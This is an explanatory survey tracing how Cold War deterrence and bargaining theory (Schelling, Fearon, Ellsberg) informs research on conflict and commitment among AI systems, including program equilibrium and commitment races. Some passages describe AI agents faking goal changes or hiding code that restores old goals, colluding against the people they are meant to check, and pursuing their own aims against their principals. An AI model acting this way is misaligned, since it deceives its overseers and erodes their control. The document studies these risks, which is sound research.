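# Cold War Deterrence and Bargaining Theory in Research on AI Conflict

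## Deterrence theory, simple games and artificial agents

Research on AI conflict studies how advanced AI systems might fight, threaten or coerce one another or people, and how states might use AI to do the same to each other. Much of its vocabulary comes from two older bodies of work on war between states. Economists, mathematicians and political scientists developed deterrence theory in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, as they tried to work out what nuclear weapons were for. The bargaining theory of war, which political scientists developed mostly from the 1990s on, treats war as a failed negotiation. Both use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

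### The problem at RAND and Harvard

Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, gave up studying sea power within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. In a 1946 essay, which Air & Space Forces Magazine excerpted in *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he argued that an aggressor who must expect atomic retaliation would suffer more physical destruction in victory than any nation had ever suffered in defeat, so no victory would be worth it. He wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on it "must be to avert them". He added that a good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an aggressor.

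By the late 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, were studying how a government could benefit from a weapon whose use would ruin both sides. A group at Harvard was working on the same question. The economist Thomas Schelling, who also worked at RAND, founded Harvard's Center for International Affairs in 1958 with Robert Bowie, Henry Kissinger and Edward Mason (Harvard Gazette, 2021).

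In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), then at RAND, argued that deterrence depends on the weapons a country would still have after a surprise attack. He was disputing the common view that neither side would dare to attack once both had the bomb. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten different points in very strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack directed at it. Besides surviving, a retaliatory force had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, receive the order, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its target.

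In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) shifted the focus from weapons to the logic of threats. He wrote that military skill concerns the application of force, whereas deterrence (a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action) concerns its "skillful nonuse". A threat works only if the two parties share some interests as well as disagreeing, because parties whose interests clashed completely would have nothing to bargain with. Two drivers who reach a crossing together disagree about who should go first, but both want to avoid a collision, and each can use that shared fear to get the other to brake.

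### Payoffs and three games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that are higher the more a player wants an outcome. A payoff reflects everything the player cares about, which may include the other player's welfare. When a player does not know which outcome will follow, the relevant figure is the expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 10 has an expected value of −1.

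A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The outcome need not be good for anyone, as three small games show. The payoffs come from Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda on how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among advanced AI systems. In each game, both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

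**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates and −2 rather than −3 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves each player with −2 when mutual cooperation would have given each −1. Scholars of international politics have long used this game to model arms races, in which both sides would gain if both disarmed but neither wants to disarm alone.

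**Chicken**

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this game, two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. If one is certain to drive on, the other does best to swerve, so there are two equilibria with one winner each, and each driver prefers the one they win. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each drives on 10% of the time, because swerving and driving on then have the same expected value, −0.1. They crash 1% of the time.

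Chicken can also be used to make Brodie's remark about uncertain retaliation precise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awarded Schelling a share of the 2005 economics prize, analysed a version of the game in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). Two countries may each mobilise over a disputed territory, and one can commit in advance to answer mobilisation in kind with some probability. The paper gives the general condition under which this threat deters. With Clifton's payoffs, a country that mobilises against a retaliation probability of q expects (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, which is less than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint when q exceeds 1/11. A risk of catastrophe just over 9 per cent is therefore enough to deter, provided that the other side believes in it.

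The same analysis shows that a single payoff can change which game describes a crisis. If a country would rather fight than be humiliated by standing by while its rival mobilises, the game is no longer Chicken. Changing Clifton's payoff for fighting from −10 to −0.5 makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides mobilise. An analyst who picks the wrong game will recommend the wrong policy, and the right choice depends on other people's preferences, which the analyst cannot observe directly.

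**Stag Hunt**

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag, or each can defect and settle for a hare. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first, but each may doubt that the other will cooperate. If the other hunter cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + p, so cooperating is better only when p is above one half. Schelling worried that a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could similarly lead to war between two parties who both wanted peace.

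Clifton, following earlier work in sociology, distinguishes two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from defecting on someone who cooperates, and fear is the loss one avoids by defecting on someone who defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both motives, Chicken only greed, and the Stag Hunt only fear. Reassurance can therefore bring about cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but not from a player motivated by greed.

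### Threats that nobody would carry out

The three tables don't show the order of moves. When one player moves after the other, Nash equilibrium is too permissive. Schelling's example was a man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. Suppose the companion believes him and closes it. Neither can gain by changing course alone, because the companion would rather close a window than die, and the man got what he wanted without having to do anything. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though it depends entirely on a threat the man would never carry out.

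Reinhard Selten, inspired by Schelling's work on commitment, closed this gap in 1965 with a stricter standard called subgame perfection. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Under this standard, a threat is not credible if carrying it out would hurt the threatener when the time comes.

Clifton applies the test to a simple case of coercion. In his example, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If the threatener can instead drop the matter without loss, it will do so after a refusal. The target foresees this and refuses. In a single encounter between agents who reason this way, the target never believes the threat and the threatener never carries it out.

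Clifton gives several reasons why parties sometimes carry out threats that are costly to them. A party that expects many such encounters may do so for the sake of its reputation. A party may also commit itself in advance by removing or penalising its option to back down. And people do not act only on material self-interest. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people typically turn down unfair ones.

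### Why fight at all?

Deterrence theory takes the danger of war as given and looks for ways to prevent it. Later scholars were puzzled by the danger itself. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that wars recur even though they are costly. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and both know that the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning and that fighting would cost each side 10. The expected value of war is 50 for the stronger state and 30 for the weaker, so each would be better off by 10 if they split the territory 60 to 40 without fighting. The puzzle is why states do not agree on the likely result and avoid the war.

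The stronger state's expected gain from war does not explain why it fights, because it would gain more from a deal. Fearon argued that the absence of a world government is not a sufficient explanation either. It explains why war is possible, but not why two governments would fight for an outcome they could have reached with smaller losses by negotiating. He accepted three explanations as logically sound. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it; at least one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the bargain; or the disputed good may be hard to divide, an explanation he thought weaker than the other two.

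Clifton's agenda lists all three of Fearon's explanations for war but treats only private information and the lack of credible promises as the most plausible causes of conflict between AI systems, on the ground that two sides could settle an indivisible dispute by a lottery weighted by each one's chance of winning. Clifton adds that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the bargainers' capabilities. Applying Fearon's explanations to AI also carries over their restrictions. He deliberately set aside wars that come from leaders' biases, and wars that suit leaders because soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He treated each state as a rational unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with one set of preferences. It is not obvious whether an AI system fits that description better or worse than a government does, and the answer depends on how such systems are made.

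### What artificial agents are like

An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing actions, unlike a tool that a person operates step by step. Most current systems close to this description are built with machine learning. Their behaviour depends largely on parameters, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the system performs as its developers want, or nearly so. Running the model means loading these numbers onto computers and giving the model input, and each running copy is called an instance.

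Whoever holds an AI model's parameters can copy them exactly and run many instances at once, which is impossible with a general or a state. The theory of threats assumes that a player is a single entity with something to lose, but an agent running as a thousand instances may not lose much when one of them stops. Copying also creates a danger that no Cold War government faced. A rival who obtained the parameters could test versions of a threat on a private copy until one worked, and only then use it in earnest. Instances start from the same parameters but receive different inputs, so they can act differently, and it is an open question when they count as one player.

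Developers can also retrain a model, which changes its payoffs and therefore its behaviour. The tables above treat payoffs as fixed, but an artificial agent's owner, or a thief, might alter them between one encounter and the next. An agent capable enough at AI research might alter them itself or build a successor. Clifton lists this ability among the ways machine intelligence could transform strategic interaction, along with stronger means of commitment and a better ability to model other agents. Other players have little reason to trust an agent's promise if a later version need not keep it. But an agent that could fix its successor's behaviour might make more credible promises than any government can.

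An AI system's parameters can in principle be inspected, unlike a leader's mind. In practice, people learn very little from reading the raw numbers, and researchers can translate only some of them into predictions of what a model will do. Developers also seldom show rivals the parameters of their strongest systems. Clifton takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could be transparent to each other, but he notes that credibility could also become harder to establish. Humans have evolved signs of intention that are difficult to fake, such as visible anger, which AI systems lack.

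### Three pairings

The phrase "AI conflict" covers conflict between artificial agents, conflict between an artificial agent and people (perhaps the people who built it), and conflict between states or other human organisations that use AI to fight or threaten each other. Clifton's agenda is mostly about powerful agent-like systems, but he stresses that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also occur among human actors who have only powerful but narrow tools.

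A concept such as subgame perfection may apply to one pair of agents and fail for another. Between two agents that calculate strictly, an unsupported threat should not be credible, by the backward reasoning above. This result is doubtful when an agent faces people, because people reject insulting offers even when they lose by it, so their threats to do so are believable. The result may not hold even between two AI systems, since Clifton expects that training by imitation of humans, or among other agents, could leave a system with heuristics much like ours.

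The ability to copy and retrain an agent matters greatly when people confront an agent whose parameters they hold, because they can then rewrite it. Agents that belong to rival owners cannot do this to each other unless one side steals the other's parameters. In a dispute between states that use AI, the players are still governments, and Wohlstetter's demand for a force that can survive a first strike applies directly, though AI may change how easily an enemy can find that force. During a crisis, a government could also face a second opponent besides the foreign one if it hands its decisions to an agent and then discovers that the agent pursues its own aims.

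## How Cold War strategy reached AI conflict research

Researchers on AI conflict cite some RAND strategists but only share ideas with others. They cite Schelling and, on threats, Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND economist. Wohlstetter's concern with surprise attack recurs in work on AI, but Clifton's 2020 research agenda, which did the most to bring Cold War ideas into this field, does not cite him. People can reach the same idea independently, so citations are better evidence of influence than shared vocabulary.

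### From blackmail to failed bargains

Schelling's most lasting contribution here was his broad use of the word "bargaining". He saw most conflicts as situations in which each side's best course depends on what it expects the other to do, so he could analyze a strike, a traffic jam and a nuclear crisis with the same tools.

Ellsberg applied arithmetic to threats in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture that RAND issued as a paper in 1968. In Clifton's example of coercion, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat. If the target believes the threatener will follow through with probability p, it expects to lose 10p by refusing, so it should give in when p is above one half. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. A threatener who is unlikely to follow through can still succeed by threatening a worse punishment. If the target would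 lose 50 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to one in ten.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shortened Fearon's list of reasons why states fight. He argued that two states that cannot divide a territory could still draw lots for it, so if they fight, the real obstacle is that neither trusts the other to accept losing.

### Governments as programs

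RAND also built programs that were closer to artificial agents. From about 1980, Paul Davis and others there developed the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a computerised war game for the US Defense Department. Human teams usually played the American and Soviet governments in such games, which made the games slow and almost impossible to repeat under the same conditions. The RAND group replaced the teams with programs that followed written decision rules. Because nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave, the analysts wrote more than one version of each government, nicknaming the American side Sam and the Soviet side Ivan. They could then run the same crisis with a cautious or a bolder Ivan.

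Clifton's reference list contains none of this RAND work. RAND wrote programs to stand in for governments, while AI conflict researchers ask whether a theory of governments describes programs. The RAND programs also had nothing at stake, so an Ivan that started a nuclear war lost nothing. Its only purpose was to help people think about an opponent.

### Would superintelligences fight?

Early arguments about conflict between superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, took place largely on internet forums. In one exchange, a contributor claimed that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because either could fake the source code it offered as proof of its goals. He admitted that he had once overstated this. Another replied that war wastes resources, so rational agents would predict the outcome and divide resources accordingly. If they could not agree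 on a prediction, they could simulate the war, or fight it in one per cent of the universe, and commit to accepting the result.

A third contributor cited Fearon by name. He thought superintelligence might solve the commitment problem, but an agent with a secret advantage would still have a reason to hide it, and one without an advantage would have a reason to bluff. He also pointed out that Fearon assumes unitary states, and saw no reason why a superintelligence had to be unitary. Others recommended Schelling's book and *On Thermonuclear War* by Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist. The exchange contains the main elements of the later research, but no formal model. The contributor who expected peace conceded that bargaining between AI systems was a very hard problem on which almost nobody had made progress.

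Carl Shulman came to the subject from the study of AI. Stephen Omohundro had argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and Shulman's 2010 manuscript on "basic AI drives" examined when this would lead to catastrophe. Clifton cites it on whether AI systems that share human aims could cooperate with systems that do not. With Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Shulman also wrote a 2013 model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the risk of disaster can rise with more teams, greater hostility between them and, surprisingly, better information about each other's progress.

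Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished a unipolar outcome, in which one AI project or system dominates, from a multipolar one, in which several coexist. Clifton adopted the distinction and connected it to a Cold War dispute. He questioned whether a unipolar outcome is necessarily safer, even though a dominant power has nobody left to fight. He cited two papers from 1964. In one, Kenneth Waltz argued that a world of two great powers is stable, and in the other, Karl Deutsch and David Singer favoured a world of many.

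### The governance agenda

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international relations then at Oxford, brought the concerns of that field to AI. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) listed great-power war among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He wrote that AI might create extreme first-strike advantages, sudden shifts in power or new means of destruction, any of which could tempt a state into a preventive war, and that it might make crises escalate faster than people can manage. Dafoe cited no source for this passage, so its resemblance to Fearon's argument that shifting power is one reason states cannot trust each other's promises does not show that he drew on Fearon, though the resemblance is unsurprising given his training.

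His work on arms races draws on the 2013 racing model, which he cites. He defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead, and asked whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He looked for remedies in the history of nuclear arms control, including the failure of the Baruch Plan (a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control) and the negotiations that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

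Dafoe left open whether the nuclear precedent would carry over to AI. He suggested six conditions that make international cooperation more likely, and judged AI worse than other fields on four of them. States would find it harder to agree on what compliance means and to verify it, they would risk more if a partner cheated, and they would be more tempted to cheat themselves. He thought a shared fear of extinction might help, as might relations between China and the West, which in 2018 he considered cooperative compared with past arms races. In his account of war and racing, the players are governments and companies, and AI is what they compete for or fight with.

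### The 2020 agenda

Clifton treated AI systems themselves as possible parties to conflict. He described the interests of Dafoe's agenda as overlapping with his own, and he thanked Shulman for comments. He studied "cooperation failure", which includes war, coercion and social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Clifton took the three causes of war from Fearon and the argument for setting aside indivisible stakes from Powell. He illustrated Powell's argument with two countries that let a trusted war simulator decide who gets a territory. He cited Schelling on how parties make threats credible and why a rational agent might bind itself to a policy in advance, and Ellsberg on coercive threats. He relied on Glenn Snyder's and Robert Jervis's work from the 1970s on Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma for the use of simple games in international politics.

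Clifton borrowed the idea of a peaceful bargaining mechanism from Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who in 2011 studied disputes in which neither side knows the other's strength. They showed that when both sides know the costs of war, a mechanism that always avoids war exists only if those costs are large enough, because it has to satisfy each side even when that side is as strong as it could be. Clifton noticed that this result assumes both sides start from the same probabilities and agree on how strength translates into a chance of winning. If they do not, they must first bargain over those numbers, and that negotiation could fail too.

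The agenda departs from the older literature in the three changes that Clifton expected from AI, each of which he supported mainly with work from other fields:

- **Commitment.** AI systems might make binding promises or threats through software, in the manner of the computer-mediated contracts that the economist Hal Varian described. Clifton also cited Daniel Kokotajlo's warning that agents could race to commit themselves before their rivals do.
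- **Self-modification.** Clifton drew on Omohundro and on a formal study by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Fearon's model has no equivalent, since it takes each state's preferences as fixed.
- **Modelling other agents.** An agent that can read another's code may predict its choices. Moshe Tennenholtz had studied this in 2004 with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself makes cooperation an equilibrium even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

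Clifton proposed case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, but thought it unclear how much they would reveal about AI systems dealing with one another. He expected them to be more useful where people remain involved in the decisions. He also warned, citing Fred Kaplan's history of the RAND strategists, that naive use of idealised models can do harm.

### The 2022 taxonomy

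Two years later, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) revised the list of causes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) They called a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved, and asked how rational agents could end up in one. They then considered agents for whom fighting is not costly in this sense.

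| Cause | What goes wrong | Place in Fearon's account | Are credible commitment and disclosure enough to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Agents hide or misstate their strength or resolve | Main cause | Yes, if agents are capable enough of both |
| Inability to commit | Agents cannot promise credibly to keep a settlement | Main cause | Yes, if agents are capable enough of both |
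| Miscoordination | Agents make choices or commitments that clash | Assumed away | No |
| Conflict-seeking preferences | An agent values the fight or the other's loss | Assumed away | No |
| Indivisible stakes | No division or side payment satisfies both | Third, weaker cause | No, because no outcome is better for both |

Miscoordination is on the list because Clifton and colleagues assumed less than Fearon did. They pointed out that Fearon supposed the parties would find an equilibrium that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else, if one exists. They assumed only that each agent maximises its expected payoff given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In Chicken, for example, two drivers can crash because each is confident that the other will swerve, even though neither hid anything or broke a promise.

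Even agents that can read each other's programs might miscoordinate. Suppose a player can submit either a program that cooperates with cooperators or one that always defects. If the player suspects that the other player's program will punish the cooperative program and spare the defecting one, the player may defect, which rules out the best joint outcome. Clifton and colleagues considered this implausible, but their assumptions about rationality did not exclude it.

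Preferences for conflict can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, war is worth 50 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker, so both prefer any settlement that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70. Suppose each side is spiteful and subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. Both then prefer a settlement only if it gives the stronger side between about 57 and 63. If each subtracts more than the other's full payoff, no settlement is better than war for both, even if they have full information and keep their promises.

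To explain where such preferences might come from, the three authors turned from strategic studies to evolutionary biology, citing work on spite that goes back to W. D. Hamilton in 1970. They asked whether training could favour spite in AI systems, as evolution sometimes does in animals. They also worried about AI systems that learn their goals by watching people negotiate. Negotiators often wrongly assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, and a system might mistake this error for a wish to see others lose. The three authors cited Fearon and Shulman but not Schelling or Powell.

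In theory, the problem of private information is easier to solve than Fearon's account suggests. An agent may be unable to prove its strength without exposing a secret weapon design, which its rival could then use against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in a separate paper that if agents can make disclosure conditional on a binding promise not to exploit it, an equilibrium always exists in which no value is wasted. Agents with these abilities would therefore fail to disclose only when disclosure is infeasible, for example because it would take too much computation. Real systems may not have these abilities early enough, since the first powerful agents may find it risky to adopt them while competing.

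The definition treats any waste as conflict, so a slightly poor trade and a catastrophic war both count. Its authors acknowledged this weakness.

The Center on Long-Term Risk published this work in a sequence on when technical research could reduce conflict between AGIs. Researchers argued in the same sequence that intent alignment, which means building systems that try to do what their overseers want, would not be enough to prevent such conflict, partly because an obedient system can still misunderstand its overseers' preferences or bargain badly. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* goes further, treating catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk in its own right and arguing that developers could not safely leave the systems to solve it.

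### Several literatures

Clifton's and Dafoe's research also converged in cooperative AI, a field that tries to make self-interested agents better at cooperating without changing what they want. Dafoe and colleagues set out its problems in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), and Clifton later worked for a foundation devoted to it. By 2025, researchers on multi-agent risk were adding collusion to their concerns about conflict and miscoordination, since agents that cooperate well with each other may do so at people's expense. Deterrence theorists had little reason to worry about collusion between the two superpowers.

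*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between AI and people, where both of his main causes of war look serious. AI capabilities are hard for people to measure, and they keep growing, so a bargain that suits both sides today may not hold tomorrow. Other writers have applied the model to states racing towards superintelligence, and a textbook on AI safety now uses bargaining theory to explain why AI agents might fight.

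In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which returns to Schelling's use of "bargaining" in *The Strategy of Conflict* to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. DiGiovanni extends the concept to agents that can make commitments humans cannot. His examples range from algorithmic trading to diplomacy between national AGI projects.

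## Commitment tactics and agents that can rewrite themselves

Commitment matters most when two parties could agree on many different terms and nothing in the situation determines which. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, the seller would take much less, and each knows this about the other. Any price in between suits both better than no sale. In the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that such a range has no natural stopping place, because at any price within it, the seller knows the buyer would rather pay a little more than lose the house, and the buyer knows the seller would rather take a little less than lose the sale. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics by which one party permanently gives up some freedom of choice, and he stated the idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

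### The house sale

Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this, so he won't believe a claim that it is worth only $16,000 to the buyer. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could make the claim true by moving the business, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. He does better to make a bet, signing an enforceable agreement with a third person to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000, so the seller can either sell at that price or keep the house.

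The tactic fails if the seller never learns of the bet or doesn't believe in it, because the buyer has then limited his own options without influencing the seller. Outside such simple examples, neither side can tell exactly how firm a commitment is. Union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation make it harder for themselves to give way, as do governments that arouse public opinion before a conference, but nobody knows how much harder.

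The third person is another weak point. He collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to accept the buyer's price if he refuses. Schelling observed that most contractual commitments have this flaw, because they move the negotiation to someone else, who may be harder to reach or less inclined to concede. The buyer could bet with many people at once, which would make it hard to bring them all into the talks.

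The seller may also have made a large bet that he will never accept less than $19,000. No price then satisfies both commitments, and the two lose a sale that each wanted. Both would now like to undo their commitments, but different ways of undoing them lead to different prices, so they may not agree on how to do it.

### "Cross my heart"

Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, to see what commitment would do without the practical obstacles. Once a buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the bargaining is over. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only accept or refuse, and does better to accept.

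Schelling then made the parties bargain by letter. A commitment takes effect when its writer signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may commit to incompatible prices before either letter is delivered. A party who cannot receive mail gains an advantage if the other knows about it, because no letter can deter that party from signing and only the other's restraint can prevent a deadlock. He also considered a population in which only some people belong to the cult, so that a stated price is final if a member names it and ordinary haggling if anyone else does.

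Schelling did not think that real people or governments had anything like this. He found it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and he thought the main questions in the real world were who can commit, how, and whether the other side will understand the commitment. Researchers on AI conflict often start from the imagined culture instead. DiGiovanni's model, published at the Center on Long-Term Risk in June 2026, allows only fully credible commitments. Much of its difficulty, like that of Schelling's letters, comes from agents acting before they know what the other has done. The mixed population also has a parallel, since people would be the outsiders in bargaining with artificial agents if only the agents could bind themselves.

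### How an artificial agent could bind itself

Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI system might add a desire for costly revenge to its own goals and reveal the change to an opponent, who would then hesitate to attack. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extended the idea to promises and negotiation. In one of its examples, two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. One has altered its utility function, the measure of success that guides its choices, so that any share below $80 counts as a disaster. The other will probably accept $20. This resembles the house buyer's bet, except that the penalty is inside the agent, so there is no third party for the rival to pay off. But if both agents have made the same change, both get nothing.

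An agent would normally protect its goals, because almost any other goals look worse by its current standards. Miller and colleagues gave three conditions under which it would probably change them anyway: it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the agent would do better still if it could appear to change without changing. It might also change sincerely but first hide some code that will later restore the old goals, against the altered agent's wishes. Rivals who suspect this will trust the commitment less, and the altered agent will have to spend effort searching itself for hidden code.

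A series of voluntary commitments can also leave an agent working against its original goals. Miller and colleagues imagined a system that wants only paperclips and allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks. To gain each other's trust, both rewrite their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third system that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks more than make up for a universe without paperclips, so they agree. The first system now works against paperclips, although it accepted each change willingly. It could have avoided this by adding a rule to the first change that forbade any later change its original goals would count as a loss.

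Someone else can also bind the agent. A developer could retrain a model until it refuses anything below a certain share. Schelling's buyer gets the same effect if he acts for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. But a developer that can retrain a model once can do it again, so the rival will turn to the developer, as the seller turned to the third person. This weakness matters most in disputes between states. Rivals can still contact a government that gives an AI system inflexible orders in a crisis, and the government can countermand those orders unless it has somehow given up the power to do so.

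An agent could instead build a successor that holds out for certain terms, hand its decisions over to it and shut itself down. The rival could then try to renegotiate only with the successor. Publishing the agent's code makes the commitment visible if outsiders can check that the published code is the code that runs, but how to check this is an open technical problem. Each of these steps removes one of Schelling's obstacles, and some bring back another. Two agents could still commit at the same time, and faster communication helps prevent this only if agents don't learn to commit even faster.

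### Programs that read each other

A commitment can depend on what the other side has committed to, rather than being a fixed demand, and computer programs are a natural way to express such conditional commitments. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2011) credits the idea to a 1988 article by Howard, but researchers on AI conflict use the version in Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

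Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. With the payoffs given earlier, two players who both submit it get −1 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither can gain by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round between purely self-interested players.

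Tennenholtz then proved that, more generally, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to by punishing it. In Chicken, a driver can get −1 by swerving even if the rival drives on, so the theorem covers every outcome that gives each driver at least −1. These include mutual swerving and a win for either driver. Reading each other's code therefore makes a peaceful outcome possible but does not determine which outcome occurs. The players still have to settle which programs to submit, and they disagree about that just as Schelling's buyer and seller disagree about the price.

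The exact-copy program is also fragile. Two programs that behave identically but differ in one variable name would defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, called equilibria of Tennenholtz's kind "very brittle". Researchers have tried to fix this by writing programs that respond to the opponent's behavior rather than its text.

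One repair uses mathematical proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to some length for one showing that the opponent will cooperate, and defects unless it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

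Two copies cooperate with each other when the limit on proof length is high enough. This is less obvious because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the relevant statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the code. By a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and the programs find that proof.

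The same reasoning can work against cooperation. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect looks more generous than DUPOC, yet two copies of it defect against each other, because a proof that both defect would cause both to defect. A developer who chose between the two programs by how friendly they seem would choose the wrong one.

The other repair is simulation, in which a program runs its opponent to see what it does. If two programs always simulate each other, neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoided this with a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. When two copies of this program meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, and both copies cooperate because each program in the chain copies the one it simulates. Oesterheld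 compared the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

The program also punishes defectors. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before and the program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time. An opponent that always defects then receives cooperation only 1 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is −1.98, compared with −1 if it cooperates. Cooperating remains the better choice as long as the program's probability of cooperating outright is below one half.

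Both repairs assume that each program can see the whole of the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) relaxed this assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their model, a program receives only probabilities over the programs it might be facing. A system that can question another but cannot see its parameters is in roughly this position. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated evolutionary process in which successful programs spread. This concerned them because when AI systems are supposed to check one another on people's behalf, cooperation between them means collusion. Transparency that prevents conflict between agents may therefore weaken human oversight of them.

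### Commitment races

Players in program games submit their programs simultaneously, but real agents may commit at different times. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this could be dangerous. He considered agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat, however outrageous, when resisting would be worse for them. The first to commit can therefore dictate terms to the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible and may do so before it has thought carefully.

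"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other's commitments, not the order in which they make them. An agent that committed last year gains nothing over a rival that doesn't know about the commitment, and an agent that can predict a rival's future commitment may already feel bound to yield.

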